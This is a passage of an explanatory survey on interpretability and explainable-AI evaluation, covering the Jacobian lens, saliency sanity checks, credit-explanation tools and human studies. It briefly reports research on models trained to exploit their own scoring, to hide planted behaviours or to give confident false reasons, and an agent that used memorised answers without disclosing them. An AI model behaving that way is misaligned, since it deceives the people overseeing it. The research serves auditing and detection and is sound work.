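Other groups can try the method with code that Anthropic released. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, the code supports small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and the non-profit EleutherAI developed its own version. Goodfire reproduced one case in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*.

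### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that turns internal activity into a list of words, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the same kind of gradient as the image maps, but measures how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect the final layer. The researchers average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

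$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here h with the subscript ℓ,t is the activity at layer ℓ for token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The method reads an activity by multiplying it by J and applying the model's usual last step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activity would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, applies the last step directly to the activity. It works well in late layers but often gives unreadable results in earlier ones.

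In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. As the model wrote the word "crookedly", the lens produced "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine" and "seven" in later ones. None of these words appeared in the model's output.

To test whether the model uses these representations, the researchers asked it to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the J-lens direction for its choice with the direction for another item, such as soccer with rugby. This brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

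The researchers also split ordinary concept vectors into a part made from J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6 to 7% of a typical vector's variance, but swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder scaled to the same size. A small share of the activity therefore has most of the influence on what the model can report.

The lens misses much of the information a model uses. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage about past events. When they asked it to predict the next word, it produced a suitable past-tense continuation, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when they asked when the events took place. So if the bank's developers don't find "flattery" in the lens, they cannot conclude that flattery played no part in their chatbot's answer. The basic lens also covers only concepts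 that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

A person still has to interpret the words the lens produces in context. In a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its own scoring system, the lens produced "reward" and "bias", which made sense to researchers who already knew about the training. The word "reward" might refer to a loyalty card if it came from a bank's chatbot.

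The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* how they discussed the report with Anthropic over several rounds in May and June, before its publication, and how it changed partly in response to their questions. Their title refers to a theory of consciousness they work on, in which the brain makes a small part of its information widely available for reasoning and speech. Gurnee and colleagues compare the functions of the brain's system and the model's but take no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

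In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. They sort the activity at each layer into clusters, calculate a separate average for each and mostly discard those that give poor results. They report that this lens more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They present the result as preliminary but have released the code, so others can check it.

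### Partnerships in science and banking

Internal features could be especially useful in science, where a model may have learned something that researchers don't know. Goodfire worked with the Arc Institute, a non-profit biology laboratory in California, on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. The 2025 Evo 2 paper reports internal features that correspond to known biology, including the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out. Researchers can check these features against the known boundaries, but they usually have no such reference for a chatbot's features. A feature that matches no known biology may be a discovery or an error, and only laboratory work can determine which.

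In July 2025, Goodfire announced a partnership with Radical AI on new materials. In September, it announced a collaboration on genomic medicine with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. The Mayo Clinic announcement describes planned work, and neither announcement is evidence that the method has improved a diagnosis or produced a better material.

The banking example is also at an early stage. In the October 2026 podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, the two Barclays quantitative analysts discussed their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. A large bank's work on this is notable because banks have mostly relied on feature attributions. Before another bank adopted the method, its validators would want to know how many real faults the internal signals catch, how many false alarms they raise, and whether a cheaper check of the chatbot's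 written answers would work as well.

### Agents that run the investigation

All these methods produce a lot for people to read, and AI agents are taking over some of it. Language models already write and score labels for internal features far faster than people can. Agents can also carry out longer investigations. In October 2025, Goodfire published lessons from using agents in its own interpretability research. In December, the DeepMind team wrote that one of the field's successes was making some investigations systematic enough for agents to run.

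At the bank, a developer could ask an agent why the chatbot keeps telling applicants to close their credit cards. The agent might collect the conversations in which this happened, compare their active features with those in other conversations, suppress the features most likely to be responsible, and report which change stopped the advice. Each step uses an existing method, and the agent mainly helps by trying many more possibilities than a person would have time for.

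Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a model-auditing system that people could use without knowing anything about neural networks. A loan officer, for example, would ask a question in ordinary banking terms. The system would form hypotheses about the model's internals, test them and explain the result. On request, it would also correct the model and predict any side effects. The paper is a research agenda with eight open questions, and no such system is available to banks yet.

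Another approach is to train a language model to answer questions about a network's activity. Barez and colleagues describe one such method, LatentQA, and *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues for training the whole explanation system at once, as a middle way between practical tasks and the older aim of full understanding. The answers are in plain English, which would suit the loan officer, but they bring back the problem of explanations that are plausible without being faithful. An agent's report is easier to check because it lists the features the agent suppressed. The bank's developers can suppress them again and see whether the advice stops.

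## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

An image can look like a sensible explanation of a network's label without being evidence of what the network computed. When a network labels a photograph as a bird, a map of the pixels behind the label often shows the bird's outline, and people tend to take this as a sign that the network used the right part of the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that draws a line wherever the brightness changes sharply. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output, even though the edge detector uses neither the network nor its training data.

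An explanation can convince people just because it matches what they expect. If the toy bank's letters gave late payments as the reason for every refusal, few applicants or loan officers would find that odd. Barez and colleagues see the same problem in research on the insides of networks, where researchers often show that people can understand a method's output but pay less attention to whether the output matches the network's mechanism.

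Tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with the model it describes. The easiest tests catch only gross failures, and the most demanding ones require a model with a deliberately planted fault.

### Repeating the explanation

The bank can start by running the same method twice. With LIME, late payments might rank first in one run and card use in the next. The bank would then have no grounds for calling either the main reason. It can also change the applicant's income by a pound and check whether the reasons stay the same.

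For a language model, developers can reword the prompt. Suppose they suppress an internal feature of the bank's chatbot and measure the drop, s, in the chance that it tells a customer to close a credit card. They repeat this for several wordings of the same question. Barez and colleagues score the consistency of the effect as

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

If the chance drops by 20 points for every wording, the score is 1. If it drops by 30 points for one wording, stays the same for a second and rises by 30 for a third, the score is 0.

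An unstable explanation can still be true of the model. If the model treats two nearly identical applicants very differently, a faithful explanation has to change too. Stability alone also proves almost nothing, since a program that gives "late payments" as the reason for every decision is perfectly stable. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found experimentally that a standard stability score for a network's explanations hardly changed when the network's weights were replaced with random numbers.

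### Randomising the weights

Randomizing a network's weights is a useful test by itself. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, so an explanation that stays the same when they are randomized cannot depend on what the network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of an image network one layer at a time, starting from the output, and recalculated the maps at each step. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Its combination with Grad-CAM also failed.

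With integrated gradients, the bird was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the positive and negative scores were in the wrong places. When the researchers took signs into account, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so the photograph remains visible in the map whatever the network does. Someone who only looked at the map could easily have accepted it.

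In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, it did no better than guessing. A method that produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels cannot be explaining how images relate to their labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans, where explanations that stay the same after a network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses do not explain the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

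Sparse autoencoders have done poorly on the same check. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained them on language models with random weights. Automatic labels for the resulting features could score about as well as labels for a fully trained model. Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 for making targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.72.

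These results are stronger evidence against the scores than against the autoencoders, which may still have learned something the scores don't measure. Better scores seem possible. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several scores on image data and found that some clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones, though another rated an untrained autoencoder above the trained ones.

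The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the randomisation test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A program that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did.

### Removing the features an explanation names

A stronger test is to remove each feature and measure how much the prediction changes. Removing the feature that mattered most should change it most. The toy applicant has both late payments (L) and high card use (U), and the model predicts a 40% risk. Removing L lowers the risk to 10%, while removing U lowers it to 15%, so an explanation that ranks U first fails the test.

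The Shapley values, LIME coefficients and gradients calculated earlier all rank L first, so they all pass. But their figures for L range from 12.5 to 30 points, and a test of the order cannot show which figure suits the bank's purpose.

The removal test can mislead in several ways:

- **One feature can stand in for another.** Suppose a different model predicts 40% for anyone with at least one of the two problems and 5% for everyone else. Removing either problem leaves the applicant's risk at 40%, as if neither mattered. The bank has to remove both to see the effect.
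- **The altered borrower may not exist.** If everyone with late payments also has high card use, removing U creates a kind of borrower the bank has never had, the same weakness that affects marginal Shapley values.
- **Removal needs a replacement value.** Late payments can simply become "no", but nobody can remove an income. Setting it to zero might raise the risk, while setting it to the average might lower it.
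- **The explanation may answer another question.** A letter that mentions card use first because it is easier to change gives sound advice, and the removal test is the wrong way to judge it.

### Commercial tools on real credit records

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, applied tests of this kind to products that lenders can buy. The non-profit FinRegLab ran the study with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school. Seven companies took part: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB reminded lenders that they must validate the accuracy of their methods for giving reasons, but did not specify how.

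The researchers used records from a national credit bureau of people who had applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. They built two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and two complex ones, XGBoost and a larger neural network, which used 652 features each. They then selected 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10% and treated them as refused.

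The companies' first task was to name the four features that contributed most to each applicant's refusal, as a lender does when it writes a notice of reasons. Five companies did so, and the researchers added four versions of free, open-source tools.

Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for the four named features. If those features account for the refusal, the model should usually refuse that applicant too. In the second, they changed the four features in the original applicant's favour, where possible, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They also ran both tests on four randomly chosen features for comparison.

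| How the tool chose four features | Neighbours approved, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Change in risk, complex models | Change in risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 9% | −4 points | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | +1 point | −12 points |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 0 | +1 point |

On complex models, LIME was barely better than choosing features at random, and changing the features it named slightly raised the average risk. On the logistic regression, changing the features LIME named lowered the risk more than changing those SHAP named, perhaps because LIME fits a weighted sum and logistic regression is already close to one. A bank that tested an explanation tool on its old scorecard could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

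The results also depended heavily on how a tool ranked its scores. The best tools kept only features that had raised the applicant's risk. Others ranked features by the size of the score and ignored its sign, so a long credit history that had counted strongly in someone's favour could appear as a reason for refusing them. With one SHAP tool that ignored the sign, the complex models approved 24% of the neighbours. Two of the three LIME tools also ignored it, so the comparison does not show how much of their poor performance was due to LIME itself. The open-source tools did about as well as the commercial ones.

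Blattner and colleagues also measured how much tools agreed. On complex models, two of the best SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four features, while two LIME tools shared 0.3. Some of the disagreement came from tools choosing different but nearly identical features, such as payments 30 and 60 days late. When the researchers grouped features by description, the SHAP tools agreed on 2.3 of the four and the LIME tools on 1.5. Coarse categories can therefore make unreliable tools look more consistent than they are.

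The companies' second task was to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. A tool could identify the reasons for a refusal well and still suggest no usable changes. For logistic regression, one tool succeeded every time with four changes per person, but about half of these were larger than any 12-month change in the records. For the larger neural network, the most successful tool got 73% of applicants approved, with an average of 538 changes. About a third of applicants received a list of changes that had nothing in common with the reasons for their refusal.

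Knowing the reasons for a model's predictions was not enough to repair it. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), lenders' traditional strategy of changing a few features did little to reduce differences between racial groups and made predictions substantially worse. Automated searches for fairer models reduced these differences more, with a smaller loss of accuracy.

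The study had an advisory board with members from about 30 institutions, and Blattner and colleagues list Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures as funders. The study's main weakness is that its tests could only rank tools against one another and against chance. They show that the best SHAP tools named relevant features, but not that these were the four most important. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide some feature names, so nobody could test the last step, in which a lender turns features into the wording of a letter.

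### Changing the model's internal parts

Explanations of a network's internal activity need tests inside the network. Suppose developers claim that a particular group of internal features makes the bank's chatbot tell customers to close their credit cards. They can suppress the group and see whether the advice stops, or keep only the group working and see whether the advice continues. If M is the rate of the behaviour, Barez and colleagues define

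$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{group suppressed}}}{M_{\text{original}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only the group}}}{M_{\text{original}}}$$

If the chatbot normally gives the advice in 80% of test conversations, but in 20% when developers suppress the group, necessity is 0.75. If it gives the advice in 48% when they replace all activity outside the group with activity from neutral conversations, sufficiency is 0.6. The developers should repeat both tests on random groups of the same size, since removing any large part of a network may disrupt its behaviour.

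Researchers also have to check what else changes. If the chatbot stops giving the advice because it can no longer write proper sentences, the group was necessary for nearly everything. Swapping activity between two conversations is often more informative than suppressing it. For example, when Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Networks often have several routes to the same output, so a part can be important even if removing it doesn't change the output. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit, a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour, typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in that behaviour. A circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. So even an explanation that passes testing may leave out the part of the mechanism that handles unusual cases, which may be the ones the bank most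 needs to know about.

### A framework with five parts

Different groups have used different tests, and some have reported only the ones their method passed. In their survey, Barez and colleagues propose that researchers report on five properties together:

| Property | What researchers measure | In the chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the effects of changing each part | The feature with the highest score changes the advice most |
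| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the named parts account for | The features matter in most of the conversations with this advice |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives new random starts, settings and wordings | A second analysis finds the same features |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Suppressing them stops this advice and little else |
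| Human interpretability | Whether people predict or repair the model better with the explanation | Staff can predict which customers will get the advice |

An explanation can do well on one property and badly on another. For example, a single internal feature may have an accurate score and a real effect but account for only a tenth of the cases.

In the proposed procedure, researchers first define the behaviour and choose simple baselines, such as random directions in the model's activity or single neurons. They then run the method several times with different settings and report all five results, including failures. Barez and colleagues concede that other formulas could be reasonable, that the pass marks may be arbitrary, and that the full set of tests may be too expensive for large studies. The fifth property needs experiments with people, which are slow and costly. A bank could still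 use the table as a list of questions for anyone selling it an explanation of its chatbot.

### When an agent does the explaining

AI agents now produce explanations faster than people can check them. One way to test an agent is to give it a problem that human researchers have already solved and compare the answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 against six published analyses of language models. In one analysis, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For each analysis, the agent had to work out what each relevant part of the model does. It made an average of 14 tool calls per part, and a second language model, GPT-5, compared its conclusions with the published ones.

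The agent seemed to do well, but the researchers found three problems with the test. First, the published answers were not always right. One paper had described a part of a model as attending to the previous word or word fragment. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 other texts, the part attended most to that word or fragment in only 42% of cases. An agent that described the part more accurately than the paper did would have lost marks.

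Second, Claude already knew some of the answers. When the researchers asked it directly about the Mary and John problem, it listed the parts and their functions without running any experiments. The researchers could easily have missed this prior knowledge, because Claude had not mentioned it during the investigation, and its answers then were imperfect and mostly used different terms from the paper. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the paper.

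Third, the scores did not reflect the quality of the research. The agent wrote new sentences to test its hypotheses but scored about the same as a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step.

The researchers mixed the agent's experimental results with scrambled ones to find out how much it relied on memory. Accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the results were scrambled, then fell sharply. So memory cannot explain all of the agent's accuracy. It could explain why accuracy held steady up to that point, but the agent may instead have recognised the pattern despite the noise. A bank could run the same check on its own agent. If the agent reaches the same conclusion about the chatbot from scrambled measurements, it is not basing that conclusion on the measurements.

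Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If an agent claims that two parts do the same job, researchers can swap the parts' weights and see whether the model's output stays the same. On four of five problems, groupings that did better on this test also tended to agree more with the experts' groupings. But the swap can only show that two parts are interchangeable, so the agent could still be wrong about what they do.

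### Planting a known fault

The most direct way to know the correct explanation in advance is to build a fault into the model. Suppose the bank makes a copy of the toy model and adds 25 percentage points of risk for everyone in one postcode. An applicant there with neither late payments nor high card use now has a risk of 30%, and the bank refuses the loan. Only the postcode can explain this refusal, so any method that attributes it to something else has failed. The bank should also run the method on copies without the fault to count its false alarms.

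In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, each to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule based on one to four of ten named facts. A third of the copies also learned to state their real rule, a third to give no reasons, and a third to give a confident but false reason based on other facts. An AI agent saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one explanation method, and had to predict the copy's other decisions.

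When the models gave honest reasons, asking them worked at least as well as any method that examined their internals. When they gave false reasons or none, methods based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. The researchers' analysis suggests that gradients reflected which facts drove the decision, while the other methods mostly reflected which facts were in the input.

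These rules look much like a simple lending policy, so the result is discouraging for a bank that hopes to check a language model's credit decisions by looking inside it. But the models were small, and the agents had only ten examples.

Researchers can also test interpretability methods on artificial data built from known features, as Korznikov and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders. TopK, one of the four types they tested, recovered 43% of the true features, far more than the other three, and 99.9% when all the features were equally common. When some features were rarer than others, all four types found mainly the most common ones, which is a concern for anyone looking for rare faults.

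How easily a planted fault can be found depends partly on how it was planted. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an investigating agent 56 language models with hidden behaviours. The agent found the behaviours more easily in models that learned them from made-up documents than in those that learned them from demonstrations. Looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent them varied prompts.

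A more serious doubt is whether planted faults resemble natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted and found its causes by editing the prompt. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

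They collected many such experiments and asked AI agents to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe a network's activity in plain English. All three types of tool had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here. The descriptions from one of the plain-English tools usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they stated that one led to the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

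The agents could only read the internal activity, so the experiment is not evidence against methods that change it. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that people with access to a model don't need to predict these results. If the bank suspects that the word "refused" prompts its chatbot to recommend closing a card, it can delete the word, generate 30 new answers and count how many still give that advice.

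## Testing whether an explanation helps people

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still not help anyone. The formula 5 + 10L + 5U + 20LU describes the toy credit model perfectly, but a loan officer with a customer waiting may not be able to use it. To find out whether an explanation improves people's decisions, researchers have to observe people making decisions with it.

### Three levels of evaluation

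Doshi-Velez and Kim divide tests of explanations into three levels, according to who takes part and how realistic the task is.

In an application-grounded test, the intended users do their real work. For example, loan officers would decide actual applications, some with the model's reasons and some without, and researchers would count the mistakes. A good result is strong evidence that the explanation works for this job, though perhaps not for another. These studies are expensive, so researchers may give the experts a shorter or partial version of the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the software's explanations with ones people have written for the same purpose. In the loan example, this would show whether the software helps the officers as much as a colleague's note does.

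Human-grounded tests use simplified tasks, often with volunteers without special knowledge. A volunteer might choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. For example, someone who has understood the toy model can predict that it will grant a loan to a borrower whose only problem is late payments. These tests suit general questions, such as which format people understand best when short of time. But people who understand a model better do not necessarily make better lending decisions.

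Functionally grounded tests involve no people. Researchers measure a proxy instead, as Billa and colleagues did when they used tree size to represent readability. This is cheap, but a small tree is evidence of a readable model only if earlier experiments have shown that people understand small trees better. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend such tests mainly for kinds of model that have already done well in experiments with people, for methods that are not yet mature, and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

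Tests with people are rare. A 2025 paper cited in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) is titled *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability With Humans*. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, notes that realistic tests with experts require considerable resources.

### Comparison groups and wrong advice

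A bank that wants to test its explanations needs to randomly assign loan officers to at least three groups. One group decides without the model, one sees the model's prediction, and one sees the prediction with an explanation. Without the second group, the bank could not tell whether an improvement came from the explanation or just from the prediction.

A fourth group could receive meaningless explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar check, in which researchers shuffled the features and their contributions and showed the results to doctors in ten cases without telling them that they had done so. If loan officers do equally well with real and shuffled reasons, the content of the reasons is not helping them.

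The test cases must include some in which the model is wrong. Reliance is how far people follow a model's advice, and it is appropriate when they follow good advice and reject bad advice. The invented figures below show how an explanation can appear to help while making reliance worse:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officers follow the model when it is right | 80% | 90% |
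| Officers follow the model when it is wrong | 50% | 80% |
| Correct decisions if the model is right in 80% of cases | 74% | 76% |
| Correct decisions if the model is right in 60% of cases | 68% | 62% |

The explanation makes the officers agree with the model more often, whether or not the model is right. While the model is 80% accurate, the explanation would raise the officers' accuracy by two percentage points, although always following the model would raise it more. If the economy changed and the model's accuracy fell to 60%, the same explanation would lower the officers' accuracy by six points.

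A questionnaire about trust would not reveal this problem, because officers in the second column might well report that they trust the model more. The bank should therefore record decisions and report them separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. It should also write down its main comparison before collecting data, so that nobody can pick the most favorable one later.

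### How many people a study needs

Suppose officers who see only the prediction decide correctly 70% of the time, and the bank hopes an explanation will raise this to 75%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the explanation has no effect. If each person makes one decision, the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.21+0.1875)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

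Here p₁ is 0.70 and p₂ is 0.75. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Three groups would need about 3,750 people, which is probably more loan officers than the bank employs. Detecting a rise to 80% would take only about 290 people per group.

The bank can manage with fewer people if each one makes several decisions. But a careful officer tends to be careful every time, so 20 decisions by one person are worth less than 20 decisions by different people. If m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same person, the bank needs

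$$\frac{n\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{m}$$

people per group. With 20 decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 180.

Small studies often find no significant difference even when there is one. With 50 people per group and one decision each, a study would detect a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% only about 9% of the time. The problem is worse for cases where the model is wrong, since these may be a small part of the data. Researchers often include more wrong advice than people would see at work, which is sensible as long as they don't present the overall accuracy as a forecast of accuracy at work.

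### Readable models and apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested whether a readable model helps people more than a black box (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who all saw the same apartments. Four groups had a model and saw the same predictions, and the researchers varied only how they presented the model. It used either two features or eight, and participants either saw the weight on each feature or saw a black box. A fifth group had no model. For each of 12 apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

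People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, so the formula clearly succeeded on a human-grounded test of understanding. But it did not improve people's estimates. Those who saw it followed the model's predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature black box, even though people would, on average, have done better by copying the model.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its predictions were far too high. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula, which showed the cause of the mistake, corrected the prediction less than people who could not. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, and got the same result.

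The experiment also shows why stated trust is a poor measure. People who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people who saw the eight-feature black box, but their estimates were no closer to the model's predictions. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not statistically significant.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew they would see a model, and could then revise their answers. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice:

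$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

where u₁ is the first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the final estimate. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1 million has a weight of 0.5. The two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box again had about the same influence. However, people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

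The fourth experiment tested this idea by adding a note that pointed out unusual apartments. With the note, seeing the formula was essentially no longer a disadvantage. The formula had apparently given people so much to read that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

These participants were members of the public who earned a flat fee, so they had less reason to be accurate than a professional would. They also judged one apartment at a time, whereas a model validator studies the formula itself. The results give good reason to doubt that showing people a formula helps them with individual cases, but they don't justify giving up readable models. A bank could copy the note at almost no cost. If an applicant had both late payments and high card use, and only a dozen past borrowers had both, the screen could warn the loan officer that the model was trained on few similar people.

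### Data scientists and misleading charts

Professionals can also misuse explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 study from the University of Michigan and Microsoft Research, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine models that predicted income from census data. Six used an additive model with its curves, and five used SHAP charts of a model made of many trees.

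The researchers had planted problems in the data and the questions, based on what other practitioners had told them about their daily work. For example, they took 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000 and changed their age to 38, the average. The model therefore predicted unusually high incomes at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything strange. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

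On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave them credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. When rating how confident they were that they understood the charts, they still gave themselves 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts that falsely presented the least important features as the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the correct charts, but they found the explanations just as reasonable and the model just as ready for use. Across both groups, about two-thirds considered the model ready for use.

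People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP. They were also more sceptical of the model when the charts were false. This is some evidence for readable models, although the two groups saw different models. More importantly for the bank, its own experts may accept a chart just because it exists. A validator's report should include at least one prediction that the chart implies and the result of checking it, for example by changing an applicant's age from 38 to 39 and querying the model again.

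### Clinicians and a biased model

In medicine, following a wrong prediction can harm a patient. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to read descriptions, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

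The clinicians diagnosed two cases alone, then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model with a deliberate, systematic bias. At random, 226 clinicians also received image-based explanations and 231 did not. Clinicians working alone had an accuracy of 73.0%, which changed as follows with the model:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
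|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Regulators had recommended explanations as protection against a model's errors, but here they gave very little protection. The estimated benefit of an explanation with the biased model was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a modest benefit is still possible. But even at the top of this range, clinicians with the biased model and an explanation would have done about four points worse than clinicians with no model.

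In University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, so many may not have been looking for bias. The researchers also suspected that images described a model's behavior poorly and that text might work better.

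A smaller study of image explanations had a similar result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans were 82.5% accurate on their own and 87.7% accurate with a model's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this increase was not significant. All the surgeons went through the three conditions in the same order, so practice may have contributed to both gains.

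### Explanations that language models write

Language models can supply the text explanations that Jabbour's team thought might help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested several formats on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 difficult cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, and the other three groups received different kinds of advice from GPT-4:

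| Advice | Gain over working alone | GPT-4's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with short reasons | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% |

Radiologists scored 7.2 points higher when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave only a diagnosis, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its steps, so some of the radiologists' improvement may have come from better advice rather than from the explanations.

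Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Among cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, but this comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a different analysis that kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4's answers and explanations were correct.

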